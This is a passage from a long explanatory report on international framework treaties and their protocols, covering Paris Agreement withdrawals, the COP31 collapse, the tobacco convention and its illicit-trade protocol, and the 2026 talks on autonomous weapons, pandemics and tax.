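This gives pledges more legal weight than most governments had acknowledged, but it is hard to apply to any one country. Today's pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming, so together they clearly fail the court's test. That doesn't establish whose pledge is too weak, because governments have never agreed on how to share out the cuts. Also, a state can bring a case against another only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. National courts may use the opinion more than the international court does.

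More than 100 parties filed their 2035 pledges after the opinion, with no visible improvement in the total. Many governments had probably settled on their targets by then, so the next round, due in 2030, will be a better test of the opinion's effect.

### American withdrawals

President Trump first announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Paris has the same waiting periods for withdrawal as Kyoto, so the United States did not leave until November 2020. It rejoined under President Biden three months later.

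On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements*. In it he told officials to give notice of withdrawal at once and declared that American obligations would end immediately. Under the treaty, the obligations continued for another year, until the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The Biden administration had filed a 2035 pledge in December 2024, making the United States one of the 13 parties that met the deadline.

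A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 went further and ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 convention. Leaving the convention also takes a year's written notice, so the United States was still legally a member in November 2026. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to Paris would have to rejoin both. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining it would need a new vote.

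The administration has also stopped taking part in practice. It stated in UNEP's 2026 report that it "does not endorse or agree with" the analysis. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other large emitter's, NDTV reports. The United States lost no trade or money by withdrawing, because the agreement has no penalties for leaving.

### No pact in Antalya

COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, was the first conference after the American withdrawal took effect. It ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without agreement on its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels.

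The two sides blame each other for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP 31. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) was written for the Third World Network, which often supports developing countries' positions. It reports that the EU threatened to walk out, while many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead points to a small group that blocked any language on fossil fuels. In both accounts, the consensus rule let either side stop the text, and the failure has increased calls to change that rule.

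Governments adopted 46 other decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, but failed to agree on two items that matter for the pledge cycle. One was the work programme on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to an Indian think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The other was guidance on what a pledge should contain, which might have made pledges easier to compare. Both items move to the next session's agenda.

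An early draft of the pact would also have asked parties to "revisit and strengthen" their pledges before the next stocktake in 2028. Without the pact, governments did not make even this non-binding request. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries backed a voluntary goal for electricity use, and the hosts launched a voluntary pledge on the environmental impact of AI.

### Retreat, or the most that large emitters would accept?

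Critics see Paris as a retreat from Kyoto's binding targets, and after a decade the pledges still imply warming far above the agreed goal. Governments can also use a pledge to claim credit for what they would have done anyway.

Defenders reply that binding targets for the largest emitters were never available. The Senate had made its position clear in 1997, and China and India refused such targets in Copenhagen. Kyoto's limits covered only a minority of world emissions in the end. Paris at least brought China into a system that requires it to renew its target. China had earlier promised only that its emissions would peak and that they would fall relative to the size of its economy. It has since pledged an absolute cut of 7 to 10% from the peak by 2035, although its existing policies might achieve much of that.

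The agreement's defenders are probably right that binding limits were out of reach in 2015. Nothing in the previous twenty years suggests that the United States, China and India would all have ratified them, and Kyoto's limits had required so little that governments gave up less than it seems by dropping them. This explains why states joined, but supporters also expected regular reviews to strengthen the pledges, and so far the evidence for that is poor. The pledges improved in the early years, but the latest full round added very little. Dropping binding limits also failed to keep the United States in the agreement, although negotiators had dropped them to secure participation.

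Instead of adopting Kyoto's targets or universal pledges, a smaller group of countries could have accepted strict limits and restricted trade with those outside the group, as the Montreal Protocol's members did. The EU now charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. Many developing countries criticised this charge in Antalya and wanted the conference there to address it as a unilateral trade measure.

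## How the tobacco convention added duties through guidelines and one protocol

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which governments adopted in May 2003, is the best-known framework convention outside environmental law. The convention itself required health warnings on cigarette packs and a ban on tobacco advertising, with deadlines for both. Its members then added detail mainly through guidelines, which are not binding, and adopted a single protocol, on smuggling and other illegal trade. They never set national targets, as Kyoto's members did, or asked each other for pledges.

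### Why WHO chose this form

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can adopt treaties but had never done so before the tobacco talks. It did so again in 2025, with an agreement on pandemics. Fidler (2003), in *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, traces the tobacco convention to 1995, when member states asked whether an international instrument on tobacco, such as guidelines, a declaration or a convention, was feasible. A year later they chose a framework convention, which they formally negotiated in six sessions from October 2000 to early 2003.

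The ozone treaties were an important model for the tobacco convention. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, gave two reasons for copying them, which were that states could add protocols as the science improved and as political agreement grew. Only the second reason really applied to tobacco. Scientists had shown long before that smoking kills, and Taylor and Bettcher thought the evidence was much firmer than in many areas of environmental law. But governments still disagreed about taxes, trade, farmers' incomes and whether their constitutions allowed an advertising ban.

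Part of the problem crossed borders. Four companies made more than 70% of the world's cigarettes and were competing for new smokers in developing countries, and smugglers moved huge quantities past the tax authorities. But many of the remedies work within one country. If Norland, the imaginary country from earlier, bans smoking in restaurants, it protects its own waiters whatever its neighbours do, whereas a country that gives up CFCs on its own gets very little protection. Because countries can benefit from tobacco measures without waiting for others, tobacco duties are easier to accept, but it is also harder to tell whether a government acted because of the treaty.

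### Eight areas and one protocol

In *From public health to international law* (2000), the tobacco-control researcher Luk Joossens discussed eight areas that protocols might cover. The convention addressed all eight in some form, but only one got its own protocol.

| Area | In the 2003 convention | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and taxes | Recommendation, plus a duty to report tax rates | Guidelines (2014) |
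| Smuggling | Duties to mark packs and punish illegal trade | Protocol (2012) |
| Duty-free sales | Optional ban or restriction | Controls in the same protocol |
| Advertising and sponsorship | Ban, with an exception for constitutional limits | Guidelines (2008 and 2024) |
| Testing and reporting of contents | Duty to regulate, if national authorities approve | Partial guidelines (from 2010) |
| Pack design and labelling | Warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces | Guidelines (2008) |
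| Tobacco farming | Duty to promote alternatives "as appropriate" | Policy recommendations (2014) |
| Information sharing | Duty to report regularly | Common reporting forms |

Official plans were less ambitious than Joossens's list but still included several protocols. A working group's draft, published by WHO (2000), would have required the conference of the parties to start work on protocols about advertising, treatment for addiction and smuggling. As late as March 2003, Fidler listed advertising, product regulation, illegal trade and liability as likely subjects for protocols.

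Some delegations in the working group had wanted general duties in the convention and the details in protocols, while others had wanted more detail in the convention itself. The second group got much of what it wanted on packaging and advertising, which left less for protocols to cover.

Cross-border advertising, for example on satellite television, came closest to getting a second protocol. The convention says members "shall consider" one. After the convention took effect, experts outlined protocols on illegal trade and on advertising, but in 2007 the members decided to negotiate only the one on illegal trade. In 2024 they adopted guidelines on cross-border advertising instead.

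### What the 2003 text required

The convention's rules on packs are specific enough for a protocol. Under Article 11 of the text that WHO (2003) submitted for adoption, health warnings "should" cover at least half of a pack's main surfaces and "shall" cover at least 30%. The warnings must be large, clear, rotating and in the country's own language. Packs may not mislead smokers about the risks, which terms such as "light" and "mild" might do. Each member must comply within three years of the convention entering into force for that country.

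Article 13 requires a "comprehensive ban" on advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years. Several governments argued that their constitutions protected commercial speech, so the text lets countries with such protections restrict advertising instead. They must still prohibit misleading advertisements and require health warnings on those they allow.

Suppose the convention entered into force for Norland on 1 March 2006. Norland had to send its first report by March 2008, put warnings on packs by March 2009 and end tobacco advertising by March 2011. Reporting is a procedural duty, while the warnings and the advertising ban are substantive. So even without a protocol, the tobacco convention passes the first part of the test for tightening.

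Other articles are much weaker. The working group's draft would have required excise tax of at least two-thirds of the price of a pack ($2 on a $3 pack), with increases in line with inflation. Some delegations found this too prescriptive, others thought it was too early to fix a percentage, and a few did not want tax in the convention at all. The final Article 6 only "recognizes" that taxes reduce smoking, says members "should" take account of their health goals, and lists tax policies among the measures they "may" adopt. Its one firm duty is to report tax rates and trends in consumption. Joossens described tax as one of the most effective ways to reduce smoking, so the lack of a duty to tax tobacco is an important gap.

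Joossens had expected a tax protocol to be difficult. The European Community had taken 35 years to agree on minimum cigarette taxes among its members, even though its founding treaty called for harmonised duties.

The duty to stop sales to minors is also weaker than it sounds, because it sets no common minimum age. It covers people below the age "set by domestic law, national law or eighteen". On liability, members need only "consider" passing laws that would make companies pay for harm.

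No member may make reservations, but phrases such as "in accordance with national law" and "as appropriate" leave governments considerable discretion. The text sets no penalties and creates no compliance committee, and arbitration is compulsory only for members that have accepted it in advance.

The convention needed forty ratifications to enter into force and did so on 27 February 2005, only 21 months after its adoption. It now has 183 parties with 90% of the world's population, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability* (2025). China, the largest cigarette market, is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and Indonesia, another very large market, never signed.

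### How a guideline reaches national law

Under Article 7, the conference "shall propose" guidelines for the articles on smoke, product contents, packs, education and advertising, but it "may" adopt protocols. The negotiators therefore required the conference to propose guidelines and only allowed it to adopt protocols. It later adopted more guidelines than protocols.

Guidelines are also easier to finish because the members adopt them by consensus and no legislature has to ratify them. But they do not create new legal duties.

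For example, the working group's draft offered two options for the rules on smoke-free places. One was a general duty to protect non-smokers, and the other listed places where governments would have to prohibit smoking, including restaurants, bars, workplaces and public transport. Delegations split almost equally, and some thought bans in bars and restaurants were not feasible in developing countries.

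Article 8 was a compromise. It requires "protection from exposure to tobacco smoke" in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places, but doesn't specify how much protection is enough. A government could plausibly claim that a restaurant with a ventilated smoking section complied.

The members closed most of that gap in July 2007 with guidelines stating that ventilation and separate smoking rooms do not protect people, so only completely smoke-free places are adequate. The guidelines give each country five years from the convention's entry into force there to provide this protection. In effect, the members returned to the stricter option from 2000, but as a recommendation.

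Turkey passed a law six months later that banned smoking in nearly all indoor public places. It extended the ban to cafés, restaurants and bars in July 2009, a few months before its five-year deadline. The timing fits the guidelines well but doesn't prove that they caused the law. Turkey could have copied Ireland, which had banned smoking in pubs in 2004, before any guidelines existed.

Other members missed the deadline by many years. In July 2026 the health ministers of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia pledged comprehensive smoke-free laws, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Western Balkans Commit to Stronger Tobacco Policies* (2026). All five countries had belonged to the convention since 2009 or earlier. In each country, between 21% and 40% of adults smoked in 2024.

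Guidelines have also added detail to the weaker articles. The 2014 guidelines on tax recommend simple excise taxes and regular increases to keep up with inflation and incomes, according to a summary by Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group. The 2000 draft had also linked taxes to inflation. A government that ignores this link today breaks no rule, because Article 6 contains no duty on tax rates for the guidelines to interpret.

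Guidelines can have more legal effect where the convention already contains a duty. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement between the members can help settle what a treaty means, and many lawyers think guidelines adopted by consensus count as such an agreement. On this view, a country that allows ventilated smoking rooms might be breaching Article 8 itself, though no international court has had to decide the question.

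National courts can also enforce guidelines once a government has written them into law. Article 5.3 requires members to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Under the 2008 guidelines, officials should meet the industry only when regulation requires it, and should do so openly. Kenya put similar rules into binding regulations in 2014, and its Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by British American Tobacco in 2019. But Kenya was one of several countries that still reported industry interference as a serious obstacle in 2025.

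### Two disputes over cigarette packs

Uruguay went further than the convention required. It enlarged health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of each pack, and limited each brand to one version so that companies could not imply that a gold or blue pack was safer than a red one. In 2010 Philip Morris brought an arbitration claim under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, arguing that both rules damaged its brands.

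The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. It used the convention as a point of reference in judging whether the two rules were reasonable. It also accepted that a small country with limited resources could rely on evidence that other members had gathered, without repeating the studies. One of the three arbitrators disagreed about the single-version rule, which neither the convention nor other countries' practice clearly supported.

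The second dispute concerned Australia, which since December 2012 has required all cigarettes to come in drab packs without logos. The convention does not mention plain packaging, but the 2008 guidelines on packs and on advertising tell members to consider it. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization that the law restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably limited the use of trademarks.

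A panel rejected the complaints in 2018, and the organisation's appeal body upheld the result in 2020. The panel refused to treat the guidelines as an international standard, a status that would have created a presumption in Australia's favour. But it cited them as further support for its finding that the trademark limits were justified. It relied mostly on evidence that plain packs help to reduce smoking.

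In both cases, the convention helped a government that wanted to do more than the minimum. Other governments considering similar laws could then expect a better chance of defending them, which may have mattered most to small countries facing large companies. The convention has been much less useful against governments that do too little, because no member has taken another to arbitration for failing to put warnings on packs or ban advertising.

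### The protocol on illegal trade

Smuggling was the obvious subject for a first protocol. Joossens estimated its scale from trade figures. In 1997 countries recorded exports of 1,009 billion cigarettes but imports of only 661 billion. Legal duty-free sales accounted for about 45 billion of the difference, which left roughly 303 billion missing, or 30% of all exports. Cigarettes do not keep for long, so the missing ones were unlikely to be in warehouses. Smuggled cigarettes are cheap because nobody has paid tax on them, so they weaken the effect of high taxes in every country they reach.

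The convention's negotiators had discussed an early protocol on illegal trade, and a footnote in their text said that talks could begin immediately after adoption, but they did not begin until 2008. The members adopted the protocol in Seoul on 12 November 2012, nine and a half years after the convention. The Montreal Protocol was adopted thirty months after its own convention.

The protocol then needed forty ratifications to enter into force. Britain supplied the fortieth in June 2018, as Medical Xpress (2018) reported, and the protocol took effect that September. The process had taken more than fifteen years. The threshold did not depend on how many cigarettes a country made or bought, so this delay, unlike Kyoto's, can't be blamed on one large country with a veto.

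The protocol's duties are much more detailed than the convention's. Anyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products needs a licence, which the authorities can take away. Companies must check whether their customers are genuine and whether they have links to criminal groups. Tobacco Reporter's *Illicit trade pact enacted* notes that countries have five years to set up tracking and tracing.

Under such a system, every pack of cigarettes has its own code, which shows where and when it was made and where it was meant to be sold. Companies record the code as the pack moves from factory to wholesaler to shop. If customs officers in Norland find a lorry full of untaxed cigarettes, they can look up the codes and see who last handled them legally. If the records show that the cigarettes left a factory for a neighbouring country but end at a certain wholesaler, the officers know to start asking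 questions there. Governments must not hand these duties over to the tobacco industry, because tobacco companies had sometimes profited from smuggling.

Cigarettes from illegal factories never carry genuine codes, so a coding system does little more than help people recognise them. Licences for manufacturing equipment are meant to deal with that part of the trade.

Progress is uneven, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025). Only 46 of the 69 parties that had to report in 2025 did so.

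| Measure | Share of the 46 reporting parties |
|---|---|
| Licence needed to import cigarettes | 89% |
| Licence needed to make cigarettes | 80% |
| Markings on cigarette packs | 70% |
| Companies must check their customers | 44% |
| Shared enforcement information with other members | 41% |
| Gave other members legal assistance in criminal cases | 22% |

Some markings, such as ordinary tax stamps, can't identify an individual pack. Of the parties with markings, 91% (about 29 countries) used a unique code for each pack. That is less than half of the parties required to report, though some that did not report may also have a system. Many countries already had licences and tax stamps for collecting revenue, so it is unclear how much the protocol changed. Cooperation between countries lags furthest behind.

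The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* lists 73 parties, including Yemen, which joined in December 2025, and Albania, which joined in May 2026. These parties make up 40% of the convention's membership. China, South Africa and South Korea signed the protocol in January 2013 but have never ratified it. China's absence matters most, because it makes more cigarettes than any other country, and Joossens had cited an estimate of more than 50 billion illegally made there each year. The United States and Indonesia can't join the protocol without first joining the convention. Countries lose little by staying outside the protocol, because it does not ban trade with them.

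### What the members decided in 2025

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025, with 160 present. WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) lists fourteen decisions, nine of which concern the agenda, elections, the budget and other routine business. None of the fourteen starts work on a new protocol.

The most ambitious decision covered "forward-looking" measures, which go beyond the convention's existing duties. Health Policy Watch's *Unprecedented levels of industry interference stalls regulations on new tobacco products* gives the example of generational bans, which permanently bar people born after a certain year from buying cigarettes. But the decision only invites members to consider such measures, and Manila Bulletin's *COP11 delivers mixed wins* (2025) adds that they are voluntary and must be consistent with national law.

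The decisions on liability and the environment also "invite" members to consider acting. The environment decision covers cigarette filters, which shed plastic and toxic chemicals. PAHO reports that members discussed the marketing of newer nicotine products, but the list of decisions includes none on it. Members used their firmest language for a ban on using or selling tobacco and nicotine products on UN premises, which requires nothing of national governments.

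Sixty parties to the protocol met in the same city a few days later. Tobacco Reporter's *Geneva Meeting Boosts Action Against Illicit Tobacco* says they agreed to compile data on seizures, set up working groups and monitor licence fees better. They also again discussed whether governments should control key materials used to make cigarettes. The protocol required them to have this researched once it had been in force for five years, a point it reached in September 2023.

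Both groups meet next in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027. Recent activity has mostly been national or regional, such as the Western Balkan pledge.

### Has the convention reduced smoking?

In May 2026 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that tobacco use worldwide had fallen by about a third since the convention took effect, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Споживання тютюну у світі за 20 років знизилося на третину* (2026). Smoking was already declining in many rich countries in the 1990s, so some of the fall would have happened without the treaty.

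In *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Gravely and colleagues (2017) counted how many of five measures (high taxes, smoke-free places, pack warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting) each of 126 countries had put fully into practice between 2007 and 2014. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of people who smoked fell on average from 24.7% to 22.2%. Each extra measure was associated with a further drop of about 1.6 percentage points, or 0.9 points after allowing for region, income and membership of the convention.

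This is fairly good evidence that the measures work, and it agrees with earlier research on taxes and smoking bans. But governments that adopt several measures at once may have voters who are turning against smoking anyway, which would make the measures look more effective than they are.

Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, tested whether the treaty changed smoking trends. They used figures on cigarettes per adult from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which together accounted for more than 95% of world consumption. Globally, they found no significant change in the trend after 2003. But in high-income countries, yearly consumption per adult was more than 1,000 cigarettes lower than earlier trends predicted, while in low- and middle-income countries it was more than 500 higher.

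The two results can both be true. Suppose every new measure lowers smoking by one percentage point, and a typical government adopts one every five years, both before and after 2003. Smoking then falls by a steady 0.2 points a year. Each measure works, but the decline doesn't speed up after 2003 because the treaty has not made governments act any faster. This is at least possible, since Joossens counted 91 countries that had tobacco laws before the negotiations started.

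A test for a break in 2003 could also easily miss an effect, because any effect would have built up slowly. The convention did not bind anyone until 2005, the deadlines for warnings and advertising came three and five years after that, and the first guidelines appeared in 2007. Tobacco companies were expanding in Asia and Africa during the same years, and incomes there were rising, so an effect in some countries could disappear in the global total.

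In a newer study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control in 171 countries*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) used the fact that countries joined in different years to compare smoking before and after each one ratified. They found lower smoking after ratification, mostly among people under 25, and estimated that ratification led to about 24 million fewer young smokers. An effect on the young is plausible, since advertising bans and higher prices should do more to stop people from starting than to make long-term smokers quit.

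For a treaty that took effect gradually, this method works better than using a single global date. Its weakness is that governments choose when to ratify, and some probably ratified because they were already planning stricter laws. Most countries also joined within a few years of each other, leaving few non-members for comparison. The evidence that the measures reduce smoking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the convention caused governments to adopt them.

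## How often other framework treaties produced binding protocols

The ozone, climate and tobacco conventions are famous partly because so much happened under them, so they are a poor guide to how often the framework approach works. Four other conventions, on air pollution, conventional weapons, hazardous waste and biodiversity, have also had decades to produce results, and all four have protocols with substantive duties. But the hazardous waste protocol has never entered into force, and some large states took years to join the other protocols, while others never have.

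### Seven conventions compared

The table lists each convention's first protocol with a substantive duty. Most of the dates come from treaty records, such as the United Nations' *Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*.

| Convention | Adopted | First protocol with substantive duties | Gap | Protocol in force | Major states outside the protocol |
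|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | November 1979 | Sulphur, July 1985 | 5 years 8 months | September 1987 | United States, Britain, Poland |
| Conventional weapons | October 1980 | Three protocols, October 1980 | None | December 1983 | United States until 1995; Egypt, Iran |
| Ozone | March 1985 | CFCs and halons, September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | January 1989 | China until 1991, India until 1992 |
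| Hazardous waste | March 1989 | Liability, December 1999 | 10 years 9 months | Not in force | United States, China, all EU members |
| Climate | May 1992 | Kyoto, December 1997 | 5 years 7 months | February 2005 | United States; Canada from 2012 |
| Biodiversity | May 1992 | Modified organisms, January 2000 | 7 years 8 months | September 2003 | United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Russia |
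| Tobacco | May 2003 | Illegal trade, November 2012 | 9 years 6 months | September 2018 | United States, China, Indonesia |

The median gap between adopting a convention and adopting its first protocol was 5 years and 8 months. Ratification usually added several more years, so the median time from adopting a convention to its first protocol taking effect was a little over 11 years.

These figures combine different kinds of treaty. The tobacco and waste conventions already contained specific duties, so their members were not waiting for a protocol the way the climate convention's members were. The weapons convention was adopted together with its first protocols. In the other four cases (air pollution, ozone, climate and biodiversity), states adopted a thin treaty first and specific duties later. The gap ranged from two and a half years for ozone, three years shorter than any other, to nearly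 eight.

All seven conventions have a protocol, partly because of how the cases were selected. Each covers more than one continent, leaves some of its rules to protocols and is over twenty years old. Legal writers also pay more attention to conventions that have produced something. Lawyers have no agreed definition of a framework convention, and a slightly different choice of cases would change the result. The 1994 convention on desertification had no protocol after thirty years, but its text relies on regional annexes instead. The Council of Europe's 1995 convention on national minorities has "framework" in its title but no protocol. Adding both would lower the share with a protocol from seven out of seven to seven out of nine. Also adding the 2000 convention on organised crime, which came with two protocols, would raise it to eight out of ten.

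A complete count would need a fixed definition of a framework treaty and a full list of treaties that fit it, including the many regional agreements on seas and rivers. Databases supply some of the information. The University of Oregon's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention On Biological Diversity* is one entry in a large collection that records dates and membership for environmental agreements. Someone would still have to read every protocol to see whether it contains a substantive duty, and measure how much of the problem is caused by states that have not joined. Recent conventions would also need separate treatment, because it is too early to count a 2024 treaty without a protocol as a failure.

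### Eight protocols on air pollution

The air-pollution convention has produced more protocols than any other in the table. *Structure of the UNECE Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Olendrzynski, 2019), a presentation by the convention's secretariat, lists eight. The first, from 1984, only funds monitoring. The other seven limit pollutants such as sulphur, nitrogen oxides and heavy metals.

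The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985) required every member to cut either its sulphur emissions or its "transboundary fluxes", meaning the pollution that crosses its borders, by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. The minimum cut was the same for every country, whatever it cost and wherever the pollution landed. The option to cut fluxes instead of total emissions suited the Soviet Union, which had a lot of territory far from its western neighbours.

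The political scientist Marc Levy (1993), in *European Acid Rain*, found that early targets often matched what governments already planned to do. In his view, the protocols worked mainly by publicly embarrassing governments that refused to sign. The text of the sulphur protocol, as published by the UN environmental treaty service InforMEA, gives some support to his account. It acknowledges that some countries outside the protocol would "nevertheless contribute significantly" to reducing pollution. So the depth of cooperation, meaning how much a treaty changes what states would have done without it, was probably small at first.

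Later protocols were more carefully designed. The second sulphur protocol, in 1994, gave each country its own target, based partly on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 covered several pollutants and set limits for 2010.

Ratification slowed as the rules became more complicated. The Gothenburg Protocol took five and a half years to enter into force, and Italy did not ratify it until December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*). In 2012 members amended the protocol to add targets for 2020. The amendment entered into force in October 2019, less than three months before the target year began, when 18 countries and the EU had accepted it (Global Issues, *Ground-breaking Clean Air Protocol to Guard Human Health and the Planet*, 2019).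 The delays mattered less for EU members because the EU had its own law on the same pollutants. Since 1999 members have amended existing protocols but adopted no new ones.

### Biodiversity and hazardous waste

The 1992 biodiversity convention required its members to consider a protocol on genetically modified organisms. In 1995 they decided to negotiate one, and they adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000.

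The Cartagena Protocol's main rule concerns the first shipment of a living modified organism, such as seed for planting. The exporter must notify the importing country and wait for its consent. The importing country assesses the risk before deciding, and can refuse even if scientists are not certain the organism would do harm. The rules for crops intended for food, animal feed or processing are weaker and mostly require countries to share information.

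The protocol has 173 parties, but they do not include several of the largest exporters of modified crops, among them the United States, Canada and Argentina. Their absence matters less than it would in a treaty that limits production, because the importing country decides what to admit and can apply its rules to goods from anywhere. The United States cannot join the protocol because it never ratified the convention.

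A second agreement, the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, covers genetic resources such as plants and microbes. A company that wants to develop a drug from a plant may need the consent of the country it came from and has to agree on a share of the benefits. The protocol entered into force in 2014, 22 years after states adopted the convention. The United States, Canada, Australia and Russia are not parties to it either.

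In 1999, members of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste adopted a protocol on who pays when a shipment of waste causes damage, but they then lost interest in it. The protocol makes the exporter liable until the company that disposes of the waste takes possession, when that company becomes liable. It also requires insurance.

The Basel Convention's liability protocol has 12 of the 20 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to the United Nations' *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation*. Of the 13 states that signed, including Britain, France, Sweden and Switzerland, only Colombia has ratified. The other 11 parties, mostly African and Middle Eastern countries, joined without signing first, most recently the State of Palestine in 2019. The *1999 Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation*, a record kept by CIL, a law centre in Singapore, also lists the protocol as not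 in force.

Even eight more ratifications might achieve little if they came from countries that mainly receive waste, because the protocol would then take effect without the wealthy states whose companies export it.

Basel's members eventually got a stricter rule by another route, adopting an amendment in 1995 that bans rich countries from exporting hazardous waste to poorer ones. The amendment took 24 years to enter into force, according to SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation. The EU had already put the ban into its own law in the 1990s.

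### Conventional weapons and autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Governments adopted it in 1980 together with three protocols, which cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A state must accept at least two protocols to join the convention.

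Members later added a ban on blinding lasers (1995), before armies had deployed them widely, and rules on clearing unexploded munitions (2003). The United States, Russia and China accepted both.

The convention works by consensus, so those powers can also block proposals they oppose. In the 1990s members could agree only on tighter rules for landmines, so supporters of a complete ban negotiated a separate treaty in 1997. Supporters of a ban on cluster bombs did the same in 2008. Both treaties have more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

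The convention's latest test is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Some, but not all, use AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg for the podcast *Global Dispatches*, traces the issue to a UN human rights expert who raised it in 2013. The convention's members have discussed it since 2014. Their review conference in December 2021 sent it back to a group of experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

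By the time of the next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

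The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the new mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or to "elaborate" one, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts have two years to write the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

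Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", and governments have at least moved from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one. But they postponed the question that divides them, and any one of the convention's 128 members can still block a protocol in 2028.

Supporters might again negotiate outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is more states than belong to the convention, and the Assembly decides by majority vote. A treaty negotiated there could be stricter, but Russia and the United States could ignore it, as they have ignored the bans on landmines and cluster bombs.

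### Pandemics, tax and cybercrime

Negotiators are now trying three other ways of combining a general treaty with specific rules.

Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part for a later annex on sharing pathogens. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would give WHO access to some of the resulting products. The agreement's target is 20% of a manufacturer's output during a pandemic, at least half of it donated.

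Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. Under the Vienna Convention, governments could join the general treaty and put off the limits. Requiring countries to settle the hard part first prevents them from claiming credit for joining an empty framework, but it also means that no part of the agreement binds anyone while they negotiate.

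The annex was due in May 2026. Wealthy countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, while developing countries feared handing over data with no guarantee of vaccines in return, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, reports that after a meeting in September, governments still had not settled which pathogens the system covers or which laboratories and databases should take part. Another round ended on 13 November with a commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, which ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, is not taking part.

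UN negotiators are writing a framework convention on tax and two protocols at the same time. One protocol covers how countries tax services that foreign companies sell to their residents, such as online advertising, and the other covers tax disputes. Governments discussed drafts of all three texts in New York in August 2026, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). The next session was due to open in Nairobi at the end of November, and the deadline is mid-2027.

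This schedule could eliminate the gap between framework and protocol, but the UN General Assembly's mandate lets each country join the convention and refuse either protocol. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, fears that early protocols could make reform harder because the drafts rely heavily on existing tax treaties. It wants clauses that prevent the protocols from locking in the current system.

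Voting rules may matter more for what happens later. Pinner (2026) reports in *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* that African governments want the treaty's members to decide by simple majority, so that no single country could block a decision, as one can in the weapons talks.

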